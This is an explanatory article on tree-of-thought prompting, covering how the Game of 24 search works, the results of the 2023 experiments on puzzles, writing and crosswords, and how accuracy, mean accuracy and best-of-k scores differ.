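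At the second level, the program asks for next steps from each of the five states. From 6, 9 and 13, the only useful step is 13 − 9 = 4. From 4, 4 and 10 it is 10 − 4 = 6, and from 3, 4 and 9 it is 9 − 3 = 6. All three steps leave 4 and 6. The labels should be more reliable here than before, because two numbers have only six possible results. For example, the step 13 − 6 = 7 from the first state leaves 7 and 9, and the model can easily check that no operation on them gives 24. The three copies of 4 and 6 take the first three places, because the program stores each state as a sequence of equations and the sequences differ. Sharon lists detecting such duplicates as an open problem, since a program can't always tell when two different sequences of thoughts describe the same situation. In this game it could, by comparing the numbers left.

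At the third level, the model proposes 4 × 6 = 24, among other steps, and the program keeps the states that hold 24. The original code then adds a fourth round to produce the answer. The program puts the three equations after the five worked examples of the chain-of-thought prompt, and the model combines them into one expression, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). In response to a last evaluation prompt, the model judges whether the expression uses each number once and equals 24, and the program returns the answer with the highest score.

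This puzzle can show how the method works but not how well it performs, because its solution appears among the worked examples in the prompts. The state 4, 4, 10 is also an example of a "sure" state in the evaluation prompt.

If the model mislabelled 4, 4 and 10 as impossible, the program would drop that state and the 126 states below it, but it could still reach the same answer through 6, 9 and 13. Even if the model called all three "sure" states impossible, the "maybe" states would move up and 4, 13 and 19 would still be in the search. When a puzzle has only one route, a single mistake can end the search without an answer. For example, every solution to 3, 3, 8 and 8 starts with 8 ÷ 3, so the search can fail if the model wrongly labels the resulting state "impossible".

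Wrongly calling an unsolvable state "sure" is less serious. If the model called 10, 13 and 13 "sure", the state would take one of the five places without leading to a solution. This would matter much only if it pushed out the last solvable state, which is most likely when b = 1. In the depth-first version, a wrong "sure" wastes time because the program searches the branch before backtracking. Neither version can undo a wrong "impossible".

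A larger breadth b therefore helps compensate for a poor evaluator. If every label were correct and each list contained a useful step, b = 1 would be enough. If the program ignored the labels and kept five of the 36 possible first states at random, at least one of them would be solvable about 69% of the time on this puzzle. But if exactly one were solvable, the next level would have 90 possible continuations, typically with one useful step among them, and a random choice of five would include it only about 6% of the time.

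### What the model does and what the program does

The model writes the equations, the numbers left after each one, the labels and the final expression. The program stores the tree, copies the remaining numbers from the model's text into the next prompt, adds up the scores, sorts the states, discards some and decides when to stop.

The model has no memory between calls. When it labels 4, 4 and 10, the prompt contains those three numbers and the eight examples, but not the original puzzle, the equation that led there or the competing states. The model never writes out the search, and one can change b from 5 to 1, or replace breadth-first with depth-first search, without changing any prompt. Tree-of-thought prompting is therefore a search procedure that uses prompts, while the other two methods are themselves prompts. When Sel and colleagues put worked searches into a chain-of-thought prompt,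 the model had to decide when to give up a branch and where to continue, which it never does in tree-of-thought prompting.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* attributes much of the method's success to dividing the work between the model and a classical algorithm. The model handles single steps and rough judgements, which are much easier than whole solutions, and the algorithm combines them. On this view, a solved puzzle is evidence about the model and the algorithm together and doesn't show that the model could plan alone.

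### Input-output and chain-of-thought as small trees

Yao and colleagues describe the other prompting methods as special cases of tree-of-thought prompting, with trees of limited depth and breadth. Input-output prompting is a tree whose root connects directly to a single leaf. Chain-of-thought prompting is a tree in which each state before the last has one child, so the program keeps that child regardless of its evaluation. Sampling the steps one after another gives the same distribution as sampling the whole chain at once, because the probability of a text is the product of the conditional probabilities of its parts.

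Self-consistency branches k times, only at the root, and chooses only between finished answers. Tree-of-thought prompting can also branch and choose at intermediate steps. Even a search with b = 1, which follows a single path, differs from a chain because it picks the best of several candidates at every step.

The equivalence applies only to the shape of the tree. In the Game of 24, the chain-of-thought prompt contains the target and the rules, while the propose prompt contains neither, so comparing the two methods in practice also means comparing different prompts.

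Yao and colleagues count self-refinement, in which the model revises a complete answer, as another special case. Sharon puts it in a separate category because each step changes a whole solution instead of extending a partial one. When revising, the model can see the whole solution at once, but it often can't recover from a first attempt that is wrong from the start.

### The same method in the terms of heuristic search

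Sharon's paper describes the method in terms of classical heuristic search, where a program explores states in an order set by estimates of how good they are. In the Game of 24, the parts correspond as follows.

| Classical term | What it does | In tree-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Successor function | Lists the states that one action can reach | The model proposes some next equations and writes the numbers left |
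| Heuristic | Estimates how promising a state is, usually as the cost still to come | The model labels each state three times, and the program adds the scores |
| Goal test | Reports whether a state is a solution | The model judges the final expression, and a program checks it when the experimenters score the result |
| Search strategy | Sets the order and the pruning | The program keeps the best b states per level |

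The model can't list every successor, because there are about |V|^ℓ possible thoughts of ℓ tokens when the vocabulary has |V| tokens. The program has to work with a sample, which can change from one call to the next even for the same state. The model also has to apply each action correctly. When it writes that 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, it proposes an action and works out the resulting state at once. Hamm and Ajanovic separate these jobs for planning problems, using one call to propose an action, another to write the resulting state, and a third to check the plan.

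The heuristic differs more from its classical counterpart. In classical search, it estimates the cost of getting from a state to the goal, and the A* algorithm adds this estimate to the cost so far. The labels "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" express a chance of success, which can't sensibly be added to a number of steps. In the Game of 24, every solution has three equations, so the number of remaining steps is already known and the heuristic is only needed to judge whether a solution exists.

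In Blocksworld the distance does matter, and Sharon gives an example in which the model estimates it. Block A starts on B, which is on C, and the goal is to have C on B. After two moves, A is on the table and B is on A. The model then proposes moving A onto C, C onto B, or B onto the table. A simulator rejects moving A because B is on top of it. Moving C onto B brings the count to three moves with none left, for a total of 3. Moving B onto the table also brings the count to three, but the model estimates that at least one more move is needed, for a total of 4. The program extends the state with the lower total, and the simulator confirms that this state satisfies the goal.

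As Katz and colleagues argue about such methods, tree-of-thought search is not sound without an outside check such as the simulator, and it is not complete even with one. The model may never propose a step that the solution needs, and the program can't recover a solvable state that it dropped to stay within the breadth limit b. Most proofs that a search is complete also assume that a state always has the same successors, but sampled thoughts can differ each time.

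The heuristic provides no guarantee either. Search algorithms such as A* are guaranteed to find the cheapest solution only if their heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost. Nothing ensures that a language model's estimates are admissible. Sharon compared a dozen published set-ups and found that all of them took their estimates from a trained model rather than computing them from an explicit model of the problem, even where a program checked the final answers.

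One of Sharon's suggestions is to combine the model's estimates with computed ones that are known to be safe. In the Game of 24, one safe rule discards 1, 2 and 3 because they can't make a number as large as 24. The rule would keep 10, 13 and 13, because their product is 1,690, so the search would still need the model's less reliable judgement to discard that dead end.

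## What did the original 2023 experiments find?

GPT-4's incomplete lists and rough labels can guide a search only if they are right often enough. Yao and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 between 5 and 16 May 2023. They used the Game of 24, a writing task and small crosswords, which they chose because GPT-4 did badly on them with ordinary prompts. A second version of the paper, published in December 2023 for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, added tests with GPT-3.5, a weaker model, and tests on two standard collections of questions.

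### The Game of 24

The puzzles came from the website 4nums.com, which ranks 1,362 of them by how long people take to solve them. The test used puzzles 901 to 1,000, so 900 puzzles on the list are easier and 362 are harder.

| Method | What the figure counts | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output | Average over 100 answers per puzzle | 7.3 |
| Chain-of-thought | Average over 100 chains per puzzle | 4.0 |
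| Self-consistency | Most common answer among 100 chains | 9.0 |
| Iterative refinement | Result after up to 10 attempts, with true feedback | 27 |
| Tree-of-thought, b = 1 | Result of one search | 45 |
| Tree-of-thought, b = 5 | Result of one search | 74 |

GPT-4 did slightly better with direct answers than with chains, getting about 730 of 10,000 direct answers right and 400 of 10,000 chains. So writing out the steps didn't help GPT-4 on this puzzle, and may have hurt. Which prompt does better varies between models. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 3.5% correct for direct answers and 10.4% for chains. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, *MDToC* (2025) reports 10% for direct answers without examples and 9% for chains.

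Iterative refinement starts from a direct answer. Whenever the expression is wrong, the program reports the error to GPT-4 and prompts it to reflect on its mistakes and try again. No other method in the table received the true result while it was still working, and being able to retry until correct is an advantage over answering once. Even so, refinement solved fewer puzzles than the narrowest tree search, which was guided only by GPT-4's own labels.

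With b = 1, tree-of-thought search follows a single path, as chain-of-thought prompting does, yet it solved 45% of the puzzles. The widest search, which keeps five paths, scored 70 percentage points higher than chain-of-thought prompting. Choosing among several proposed equations at each step accounts for 41 of those points, and keeping five paths instead of one accounts for the other 29. The split is approximate because the two methods also use different prompts.

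The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Chain-of-thought's success rate rises from 4% to 49% if a puzzle counts as solved when at least one of 100 chains solves it. A later rerun of the tree-of-thought search at b = 5 solved 69% of puzzles, compared with 74% originally.

### Proposing steps and judging them

GPT-3.5 did much worse with the same method. It solved 19% of the puzzles with tree-of-thought prompting, even after Yao and colleagues put three examples in the propose prompt instead of one. Direct answers reached 6% and chains 3%. (Their text says that chains beat direct answers for GPT-3.5, but these figures show the opposite.)

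To find out which half of the method held GPT-3.5 back, they let one model propose the steps and the other judge them.

| Model that proposes steps | Model that judges states | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19 |

Using the weaker model as the judge lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points, while using it to propose steps lowered it by 43. This makes sense because the judge can only choose among the proposed steps.

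Chen and colleagues separated proposing steps from judging them more cleanly by replacing one of the models with a program that knew the solutions and proposed or selected a useful step with a set probability. With a simulated judge, Llama 3.1 70B's lead over the 8B version grew as the judge became more accurate. With a simulated proposer, the 8B and 70B models and a 27B model from Google were almost equally good judges.

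They also ran complete searches in which language models did both jobs. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five answers per puzzle, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 74%.

| Method | Llama 3 8B answers or proposes | Llama 3 70B answers or proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| Tree-of-thought, judged by Gemma 2B | 0.2 | 10.8 |
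| Tree-of-thought, judged by Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 33.4 |
| Tree-of-thought, judged by Llama 3 70B | 1.9 | 33.8 |

With the 8B model proposing, tree search did worse than simply asking for the answer, even when the 70B model was the judge. With the 70B model proposing, the 8B judge was as good as the 70B one. But using Google's Gemma 2B as the judge removed nearly all of the gain over chain-of-thought prompting, so the judge's quality is unimportant only above some minimum.

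Smaller models often copied an example from the prompt instead of combining their three equations into the final expression, so part of the 8B model's trouble was unrelated to finding a solution. These experiments, like the 2023 set-up, count this step as generation, so "generation" includes some plain copying and formatting as well as choosing good moves.

### Writing a passage

The writing task had 100 inputs. Each was a set of four random sentences, and the model had to write a passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of the sentences. In one input, the sentences were about doing a handstand, the smell of space, a woman who uses sign language to put off an unwanted admirer, and the different impressions people have of one another.

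The chain-of-thought prompt asks for a short plan and then the passage. The tree search produces five plans and five passages and holds a vote on each set. For the handstand input, one plan simply went from one topic to the next and got none of the five votes. Another presented all four topics as parts of an unusual self-help book and got three.

There is no correct passage to compare the results with, so Yao and colleagues measured coherence in two ways. They had GPT-4 score each passage from 1 to 10 five times and averaged the scores. Some of the authors also compared pairs of passages, one written with chain-of-thought prompting and one with tree-of-thought prompting, without knowing which was which.

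| Method | Average GPT-4 score |
|---|---|
| Input-output | 6.19 |
| Chain-of-thought | 6.93 |
| Tree-of-thought | 7.56 |
| Input-output, then refinement | 7.67 |
| Tree-of-thought, then refinement | 7.91 |

| Judgement on 100 pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Tree-of-thought passage more coherent | 41 |
| Chain-of-thought passage more coherent | 21 |
| Similar | 38 |

The five scores for one passage usually differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.56, so over 100 inputs random scoring error is far too small to explain the 0.63 gap between tree-of-thought and chain-of-thought prompting. Shared bias is a bigger concern, because GPT-4 both chose the winning plan and passage by vote and scored the result. Tree-of-thought could therefore have gained simply by selecting text that GPT-4 tends to rate highly.

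The human comparison partly protects against this. If the judges had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 41 to 21 would come up less than 2% of the time. But the judges were authors of the paper, who knew the method and had an interest in its success. Hiding the labels doesn't remove every clue about which method was used. The judges also didn't compare either method with direct answers.

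In the refinement step, the model reread its passage up to five times and rewrote it unless it found the passage perfectly coherent. A single direct answer refined this way scored slightly higher than tree search without refinement. Yao and colleagues suggest treating refinement as a third way of generating thoughts, in which the model revises an old thought to produce a new one.

The writing task also tests planning less than its description suggests. GPT-4 can write some passage from any plan, whereas in the Game of 24 it can get stuck with numbers such as 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. The experiment mostly shows that choosing the best of five candidates at each of two steps gives better text than taking the first attempt. This also helped the weaker model, as GPT-3.5 with tree search scored higher than GPT-4 answering directly.

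### Crosswords

The crosswords were five squares by five, with five clues across and five down, so each answer is a five-letter word and every letter belongs to two words. Yao and colleagues took 156 of them from the website GooBix and tested every fifth puzzle among the first hundred, 20 in all, because neighbouring puzzles had similar clues. They used another five as examples in the prompts. The model gave the whole grid at once under input-output prompting, while under chain-of-thought prompting it listed the words across and then the words down.

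At each state of the depth-first tree search, the program turned the letters already in the grid into patterns for the remaining clues. It then prompted GPT-4 five times for words to fill in next, with a confidence level for each. It combined the five lists into one ranking and tried the top-ranked word first.

GPT-4 then judged, for each remaining clue, whether some word could still fit. If it found any clue impossible, the program abandoned the state and went back. In one example, the grid had TASKS and MOTOR in the first two rows and SALON in the fourth. That left the pattern T M _ S _ for the clue "To heap", which GPT-4 labelled impossible. The intended answer is probably AMASS, which fits MOTOR and SALON but not TASKS, so the label was correct and the mistake was in the first row.

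The search couldn't change letters already in the grid except by backtracking, and it stopped after 100 steps. The program then returned the state with the most words filled in, or the first of these if there were several.

The scores below are the percentages of correct letters, correct words and completely solved puzzles. The input-output and chain-of-thought scores are averages over ten answers per puzzle.

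| Method | Letters | Words | Whole puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output | 38.7 | 14 | 0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 40.6 | 15.6 | 1 |
| Tree-of-thought | 78 | 60 | 20 |
| Tree-of-thought, best state chosen with the solution | 82.4 | 67.5 | 35 |
| Tree-of-thought without pruning | 65.4 | 41.5 | 5 |
| Tree-of-thought without backtracking | 54.6 | 20 | 5 |

The advantage of tree-of-thought over chain-of-thought depends on how much credit a partly correct grid gets. Tree-of-thought's share of correct letters was about twice as high, its share of correct words nearly four times as high and its share of fully solved puzzles 20 times as high. The last ratio is the largest but rests on the least evidence, because it compares four solved puzzles out of 20 with two correct grids out of 200 chain-of-thought answers.

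Partial credit is useful here because it can distinguish between methods that almost never finish a puzzle. But it can also make a method look closer to finishing than it is. With 78% of the letters right, an average grid still has five or six squares wrong or empty, which would be a failure in a planning problem scored as strictly as the Game of 24.

The last three rows of the table show what each part of the search contributed. For the first of these rows, the experimenters picked the best state the search had visited, which requires knowing the solution. The search reached the right grid in seven puzzles but returned it in only four, because its simple rule for choosing the final output missed the other three.

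Without pruning, the results were worse on every measure. The search still found the correct grid in four puzzles but returned it in only one. Three of those four were puzzles that the search with pruning hadn't solved within 100 steps, so the two versions together reached the solution in ten of the 20 puzzles.

Pruning could discard a solution partly because of gaps in GPT-4's vocabulary. Small crosswords often use rare or obsolete words, and GPT-4 treated "agend", an old form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". It sometimes labeled a word impossible even when the grid was complete and correct.

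The version without backtracking always filled in the most promising word and could overwrite earlier ones. It got 20% of the words right, not far above chain-of-thought prompting. But it also stopped after 20 steps instead of 100, so the shorter search may also have contributed to the drop from 60%. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) cites a run by Chi, Yang and Klein on the same 20 puzzles that keeps backtracking but stops after 20 steps. It got 64.8% of the letters and 39.5% of the words right, and solved one whole puzzle. If the two runs are comparable, about half of the drop in words comes from the shorter search and half from the loss of backtracking.

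Some of tree-of-thought's gain over chain-of-thought on crosswords probably comes from the program working out the letter patterns and putting them in the prompt. A model that writes a chain has to keep track of the crossing letters itself. Sel and colleagues later found that, on Blocksworld and Logistics, restating the current state helped GPT-4 more than worked examples of search did. The crossword experiment didn't test chains with restated letter patterns, so it is unclear how much of the increase from 15.6% to 60% of words this would explain.

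### Tasks that chains already solve

The December version added a test on questions that GPT-4 could mostly answer. Yao and colleagues drew 100 random questions each from GSM8K, the school maths collection that Kang and colleagues also used, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions whose answers depend on several unstated facts. They gave no worked examples and reused the design of the writing task, with strategies in place of plans and solutions in place of passages.

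| Method | GSM8K (% correct) | StrategyQA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output | 51 | 73 |
| Chain-of-thought | 86 | 82 |
| Tree-of-thought | 90 | 83 |

Most of the improvement came from writing out steps, which added 35 points on GSM8K and 9 on StrategyQA. Tree-of-thought then added four correct answers out of 100 on GSM8K and one on StrategyQA, differences small enough that they could be chance. Yao and colleagues had expected little further gain, because GPT-4 with chain-of-thought was already good at these tasks and StrategyQA mainly requires knowledge that a search can't supply. They recommend tree-of-thought for problems that chain-of-thought can't solve, or for smaller models on ordinary tasks.

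Chen and colleagues tested Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle that falls between these questions and the Game of 24. Each character always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which from their statements. With three characters, there are only eight possible answers. Tree search raised Llama 3.1 70B's success rate from 40% to 52%, a much smaller gain than on the Game of 24, where the same kind of search more than tripled the success rate of chain-of-thought prompting.

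Choosing tasks that GPT-4 fails is a fair way to show that search can help, since a method can't improve much on a score of 86%. But it also means the jump from 4% to 74% is close to the largest effect one could expect, and the GSM8K figures are a better guide to how much search helps with ordinary questions.

### A separate design for each task

Yao and colleagues say an advantage of tree-of-thought prompting is that users can change the thoughts, prompts, evaluator and search algorithm independently, without training the model. In their experiments, a person made all these choices separately for each of the three main tasks, while input-output and chain-of-thought prompting needed little more than a prompt. Some of the difference in results may therefore be due to the designer's knowledge of the task.

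Others have found that the designs don't transfer easily between models. Chen and colleagues began with the original Game of 24 prompts, but the open models didn't follow the task well enough. The researchers added examples, stated in the prompt that each step must leave one fewer number, and wrote a filter to remove steps with the wrong remaining numbers. GPT-3.5 had also needed a longer propose prompt in the 2023 runs. The original wording evidently suited GPT-4 in particular.

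*Framework of Thoughts* (Fricke, Malberg and Groh, 2026) makes the same criticism of the whole family of methods. A person has to specify the structure for each type of problem, and few researchers tune the settings systematically, so it is often unclear whether one method beats another because of its structure or because of a lucky choice of parameters. Fricke, Malberg and Groh rebuilt the Game of 24 search for GPT-4o and ran it on the same 100 puzzles, where it solved 63%. They then used 200 other puzzles to search automatically for better settings, keeping the cost at or below the original level, and the success rate rose to 66%.

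For GPT-4o and the same named method, *MDToC* reports 88%. Its figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, 19% and 74%, match the 2023 figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they may come from the earlier paper. The GPT-4o figure can't, since that model didn't exist in 2023. Different prompts, settings or test puzzles could explain the 25-point gap between 63% and 88%. The gap is nearly as large as GPT-4's gain in 2023 from keeping five paths instead of one.

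## What is the difference between accuracy and mean accuracy?

Some of the percentages from the 2023 experiments are averages over 100 answers per puzzle, and others come from a single vote or a single search.

Accuracy is the share of problems answered correctly when each problem gets one final answer, and mean accuracy is the average score over several answers per problem. If the answers come from the same model with the same prompt and temperature, both estimate the same quantity, but mean accuracy varies less between runs. Larger differences appear when the score is based on a vote among the answers, or when a problem counts as solved if any of them is right.

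### Five scores for the same answers

Suppose a test has N problems and the model gives k answers to each. Let r(i, j) be 1 if answer j to problem i is correct and 0 otherwise. Let pᵢ be the chance that a single answer to problem i is correct. Let v(i) be 1 if the most common of the k answers to problem i is correct and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ r(i, 1) | (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ |
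| Mean accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ r(i, j) | (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ |
| Majority-vote accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ v(i) | depends on the wrong answers too |
| Best-of-k accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ r(i, j) | (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] |
| All-k accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ r(i, j) | (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢᵏ |

The last two expected values assume that the k answers are independent. All k answers to a problem then fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Many papers call best-of-k accuracy pass@k or coverage, and all-k accuracy pass^k.

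With one chain per puzzle, GPT-4's score on the 100 test puzzles could easily have been anywhere from 1% to 8%. Yao and colleagues sampled 10,000 chains, so their estimate of 4% for those puzzles is accurate to within about half a percentage point.

At a temperature of 0, which Valmeekam and colleagues used in their Blocksworld tests, each pᵢ is close to 0 or 1, so all five measures are nearly equal. A score measured at this temperature doesn't show whether the model would have solved a failed problem on a second try at a higher temperature.

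The two measures can differ widely. For example, two methods might each try four puzzles five times. A "steady" method solves one puzzle all five times and never solves the other three. A "scattered" method solves each puzzle exactly once.

| Measure | Steady method (%) | Scattered method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 25 | 20 |
| Best-of-5 accuracy | 25 | 100 |
| All-5 accuracy | 25 | 0 |

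### Which scores need a verifier at run time

An experimenter who can check answers can compute all five scores afterwards. Someone using the model usually can't check the answers, so some scores may not describe what that user would get. Accuracy and mean accuracy describe the result of asking once. A vote only requires comparing the answers with each other. Best-of-k accuracy describes the user's result only if a sound verifier can pick out a correct answer among the k at run time.

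SymPy can check whether a Game of 24 answer is correct. Correctness is harder to judge in a crossword, because a grid can contain ten real words that cross properly and still differ from the intended solution.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, note that few fields have a reliable general verifier. Code has test suites and formal proofs have proof checkers, but even a test suite can let a wrong program through. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) first derives the best-of-k formula for a perfect verifier and treats imperfect ones separately. The distinction matters when k is large. Suppose a verifier accepts one wrong answer in 100. On a puzzle the model never solves, a user who draws up to 100 answers would end up with a false solution about 63% of the time.

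Extra answers help much less without a verifier, because a majority vote helps only on problems where the model's most common answer is right. As the number of answers k grows, majority-vote accuracy levels off at the share of such problems.

Bay and Yearick call the difference between best-of-k and vote accuracy the identifiability gap. It consists of problems where the model produces a correct answer but the vote doesn't pick it. On the Game of 24, at least one of GPT-4's 100 chains was correct for 49 puzzles, but voting over 100 chains solved 9. Some of that gap comes from votes split between different correct expressions.

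"Best-of-N" often means drawing N answers and returning the one that a trained scoring model rates highest. That answer can be wrong, so the method's result is an ordinary accuracy. In their "best of 100" results, Yao and colleagues instead count a problem as solved if any of the 100 answers is correct.

### Direct answers and chains change places

On mean accuracy, direct answers beat chains on the Game of 24. On best-of-100 accuracy, the chains win.

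| Measure | Direct answers | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over 100 answers | 7.3% | 4.0% |
| Best-of-100 accuracy | 33% | 49% |
| Correct answers per puzzle solved at least once | about 22 in 100 | about 8 in 100 |

The last row follows from the other two. The roughly 730 correct direct answers were for 33 puzzles, and the roughly 400 correct chains were for 49. GPT-4 therefore solved more puzzles at least once when it wrote out steps, but it solved them less reliably than the ones it solved by answering directly.

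Yao and colleagues don't explain this pattern. One possibility is that GPT-4 could answer directly only when the numbers suggested a familiar expression, which it then found quite often. With chain-of-thought prompting, it may have chosen the first operation almost at random, so most attempts failed but some began with the one operation that works.

The direct answer is better for someone who asks once and can't check the result, but chains are better for someone who has a verifier and 100 tries, if the chains' greater length doesn't matter.

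Experimenters don't have to draw new answers to find out what happens at smaller values of k. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) gives the standard unbiased estimate. If c of n answers to a problem are correct, the estimated best-of-k score for that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. With one correct answer in eight and k = 4, the estimate is 1 − 35/70 = 50%. Putting 1/8 straight into 1 − (1 − p)⁴ would give only 41%.

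### Why 100 chains solved only half the puzzles

If a single chain had the same 4% chance of solving every puzzle, 100 chains would all fail on a given puzzle with probability 0.96¹⁰⁰, which is less than 2%. They would therefore solve about 98% of the puzzles, but they solved 49%. For direct answers, the same calculation gives over 99%, but the result was 33%. The chance of success must therefore differ greatly from puzzle to puzzle.

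This is because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ rises steeply for small p and then flattens, so a high chance on one puzzle can't make up for a low chance on another. Two puzzles with a 25% chance each have a 44% chance of being solved within two tries. If one has a 50% chance and the other none, the average for a single try is still 25%, but the average for two tries drops to 37.5%. Bay and Yearick prove in general that, for a given mean accuracy, any spread in difficulty lowers best-of-k accuracy.

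The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved within k answers. It compares puzzles that are all equally likely to be solved with the simplest unequal case. In that case, shown in the "concentrated" columns, each answer has the same chance of being correct on every puzzle that GPT-4 solved at least once (22% for direct answers, 8% for chains of thought), and no chance on the rest.

| k | Direct, equal puzzles | Chains, equal puzzles | Direct, concentrated | Chains, concentrated |
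|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 31.5 | 18.5 | 23.5 | 17.0 |
| 10 | 53.1 | 33.5 | 30.3 | 28.1 |
| 20 | 78.0 | 55.8 | 32.8 | 40.1 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 33.0 | 49.0 |

If all puzzles were equally hard, direct answers would lead at every k. In the concentrated version, chains overtake them after about 12 answers. Difficulty varies more smoothly across real puzzles, and a smooth spread that fits the same results puts the crossing at around eight answers. Both crossing points are estimates, because only the first and last rows correspond to published results.

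GPT-4's chains solved some of the test puzzles repeatedly and about half of them never, and differences in how hard the puzzles are for people don't explain this. According to Bud Ecosystem's *Game of 24 Dataset*, a copy of the puzzle list, people solve about 80–90% of the puzzles ranked between 900 and 1,100, usually in 10 to 15 seconds, so the test puzzles are about equally hard for people.

Other tests show the same pattern. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 problems from a collection of competition mathematics. On each single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The score for the whole collection improved much more slowly. It followed a power law:

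−log(best-of-k accuracy) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when enough problems have a chance of success very close to zero. The easy problems are soon used up, and most later attempts go to problems that need hundreds or thousands of tries.

GPT-4 might therefore be unable to solve the 51 puzzles that no chain solved, or just very unlikely to. If a puzzle has a 0.7% chance of being solved, 100 chains miss it about half the time. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same point about their own data, that one cannot measure a probability smaller than about 1/n from n samples. The 49% is for k = 100 and would probably rise with more chains.

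### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

Best-of-k accuracy measures coverage, the share of problems a method solves in at least one of k tries. All-k accuracy measures reliability, the share it solves in all k tries. A claim that a model "can plan" could refer to either.

Measuring coverage is reasonable because it shows whether a model can produce a correct line of reasoning, even if that isn't its most likely one. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* uses best-of-k accuracy for this reason, to measure how far training extends a model's reasoning. One correct chain in 100 shows that GPT-4 can write a solution to that puzzle.

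However, random guessing also produces coverage, without any planning. Suppose a program tries to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13 by choosing two numbers and an operation at random at each step. Nine of the 3,888 equally likely ways to play end in 24, so the program has a 0.23% chance of success on one try, about 21% within 100 tries and about 90% within 1,000. Reports of best-of-100 accuracy on small puzzles should therefore include a random player's score on the same puzzles.

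Mean accuracy can't distinguish between the two either. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested current models eight times on each of its auditing tasks. The figures below are the percentages of tasks that a model solves on one try and on all eight.

| Model | One try | All eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69 | 44 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 29 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28 | 18 |

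GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same mean accuracy, but GLM-5.2 succeeds on every try for about a sixth of the tasks, while Kimi K3 does so for none. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds at least once in eight tries on 87% of tasks.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, and their ranking depended on the measure used. Kimi-K3 solved the most tasks at least once (93.89%), but it solved 17.60% in all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 solved the most tasks in all 20 attempts (47.53%). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on mean accuracy and second on tasks solved in all 20 attempts.

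A better method can also raise mean accuracy without solving any new problems. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had two models diagnose the causes of failures in three passes over the same cases. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for the stronger model, Sol, than for the weaker one, Luna. But the share solved in some passes and missed in others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that when models worked in several steps instead of one, most of the gains were on tasks they had already solved some of the time.

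For planning, the two kinds of gain should be interpreted differently. A person who has worked out how to play the Game of 24 solves most puzzles on most attempts. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 succeeded on about 8% of attempts at the puzzles it solved at least once, which looks more like a search that occasionally finds a solution than a procedure it could apply at will. Its direct answers were more reliable, with a 22% success rate on the 33 puzzles it solved that way, but that rate is still low.

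### How the released code counts five answers

The 74% for tree-of-thought prompting is ambiguous for a different reason. With b = 5, the search ends with up to five different answers to each puzzle, and there is more than one way to combine them into a score.

In the code released with Yao (2023), run.py keeps two running totals. For each puzzle, cnt_avg increases by the share of returned answers that are correct, and cnt_any increases by 1 if any returned answer is correct. The program then divides both totals by the number of puzzles and prints the results. When it draws 100 direct answers or chains of thought instead of searching, these results are the mean accuracy and the best-of-100 accuracy, respectively.

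The program's checker confirms that an answer uses exactly the given numbers and equals 24. It doesn't check which operations the expression uses, so for 1, 1, 2 and 5 it would accept (5² − 1) × 1. This gap is unlikely to matter, because every example in the prompts uses only the four permitted operations.

Neither the code nor Yao's description of it shows which of the two totals became the published 74%. Yao ran the original experiment in a separate notebook, so the released program may not have produced that figure. Yao's getting-started example prints only the first of the five answers, which suggests a third possible score, the accuracy of the top-ranked answer.

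The average, the "any" total and the top-ranked score could differ a lot. If one of the five answers to a puzzle is correct, the average adds 0.2, the "any" total adds 1, and the top-ranked score depends on whether that answer is ranked first. Unfinished attempts would also lower the average, since they can fill the rest of the list when fewer than five states have reached 24. An average of 74% would need about 370 correct answers out of 500, so the published figure is more likely to count any correct answer or the top-ranked one.

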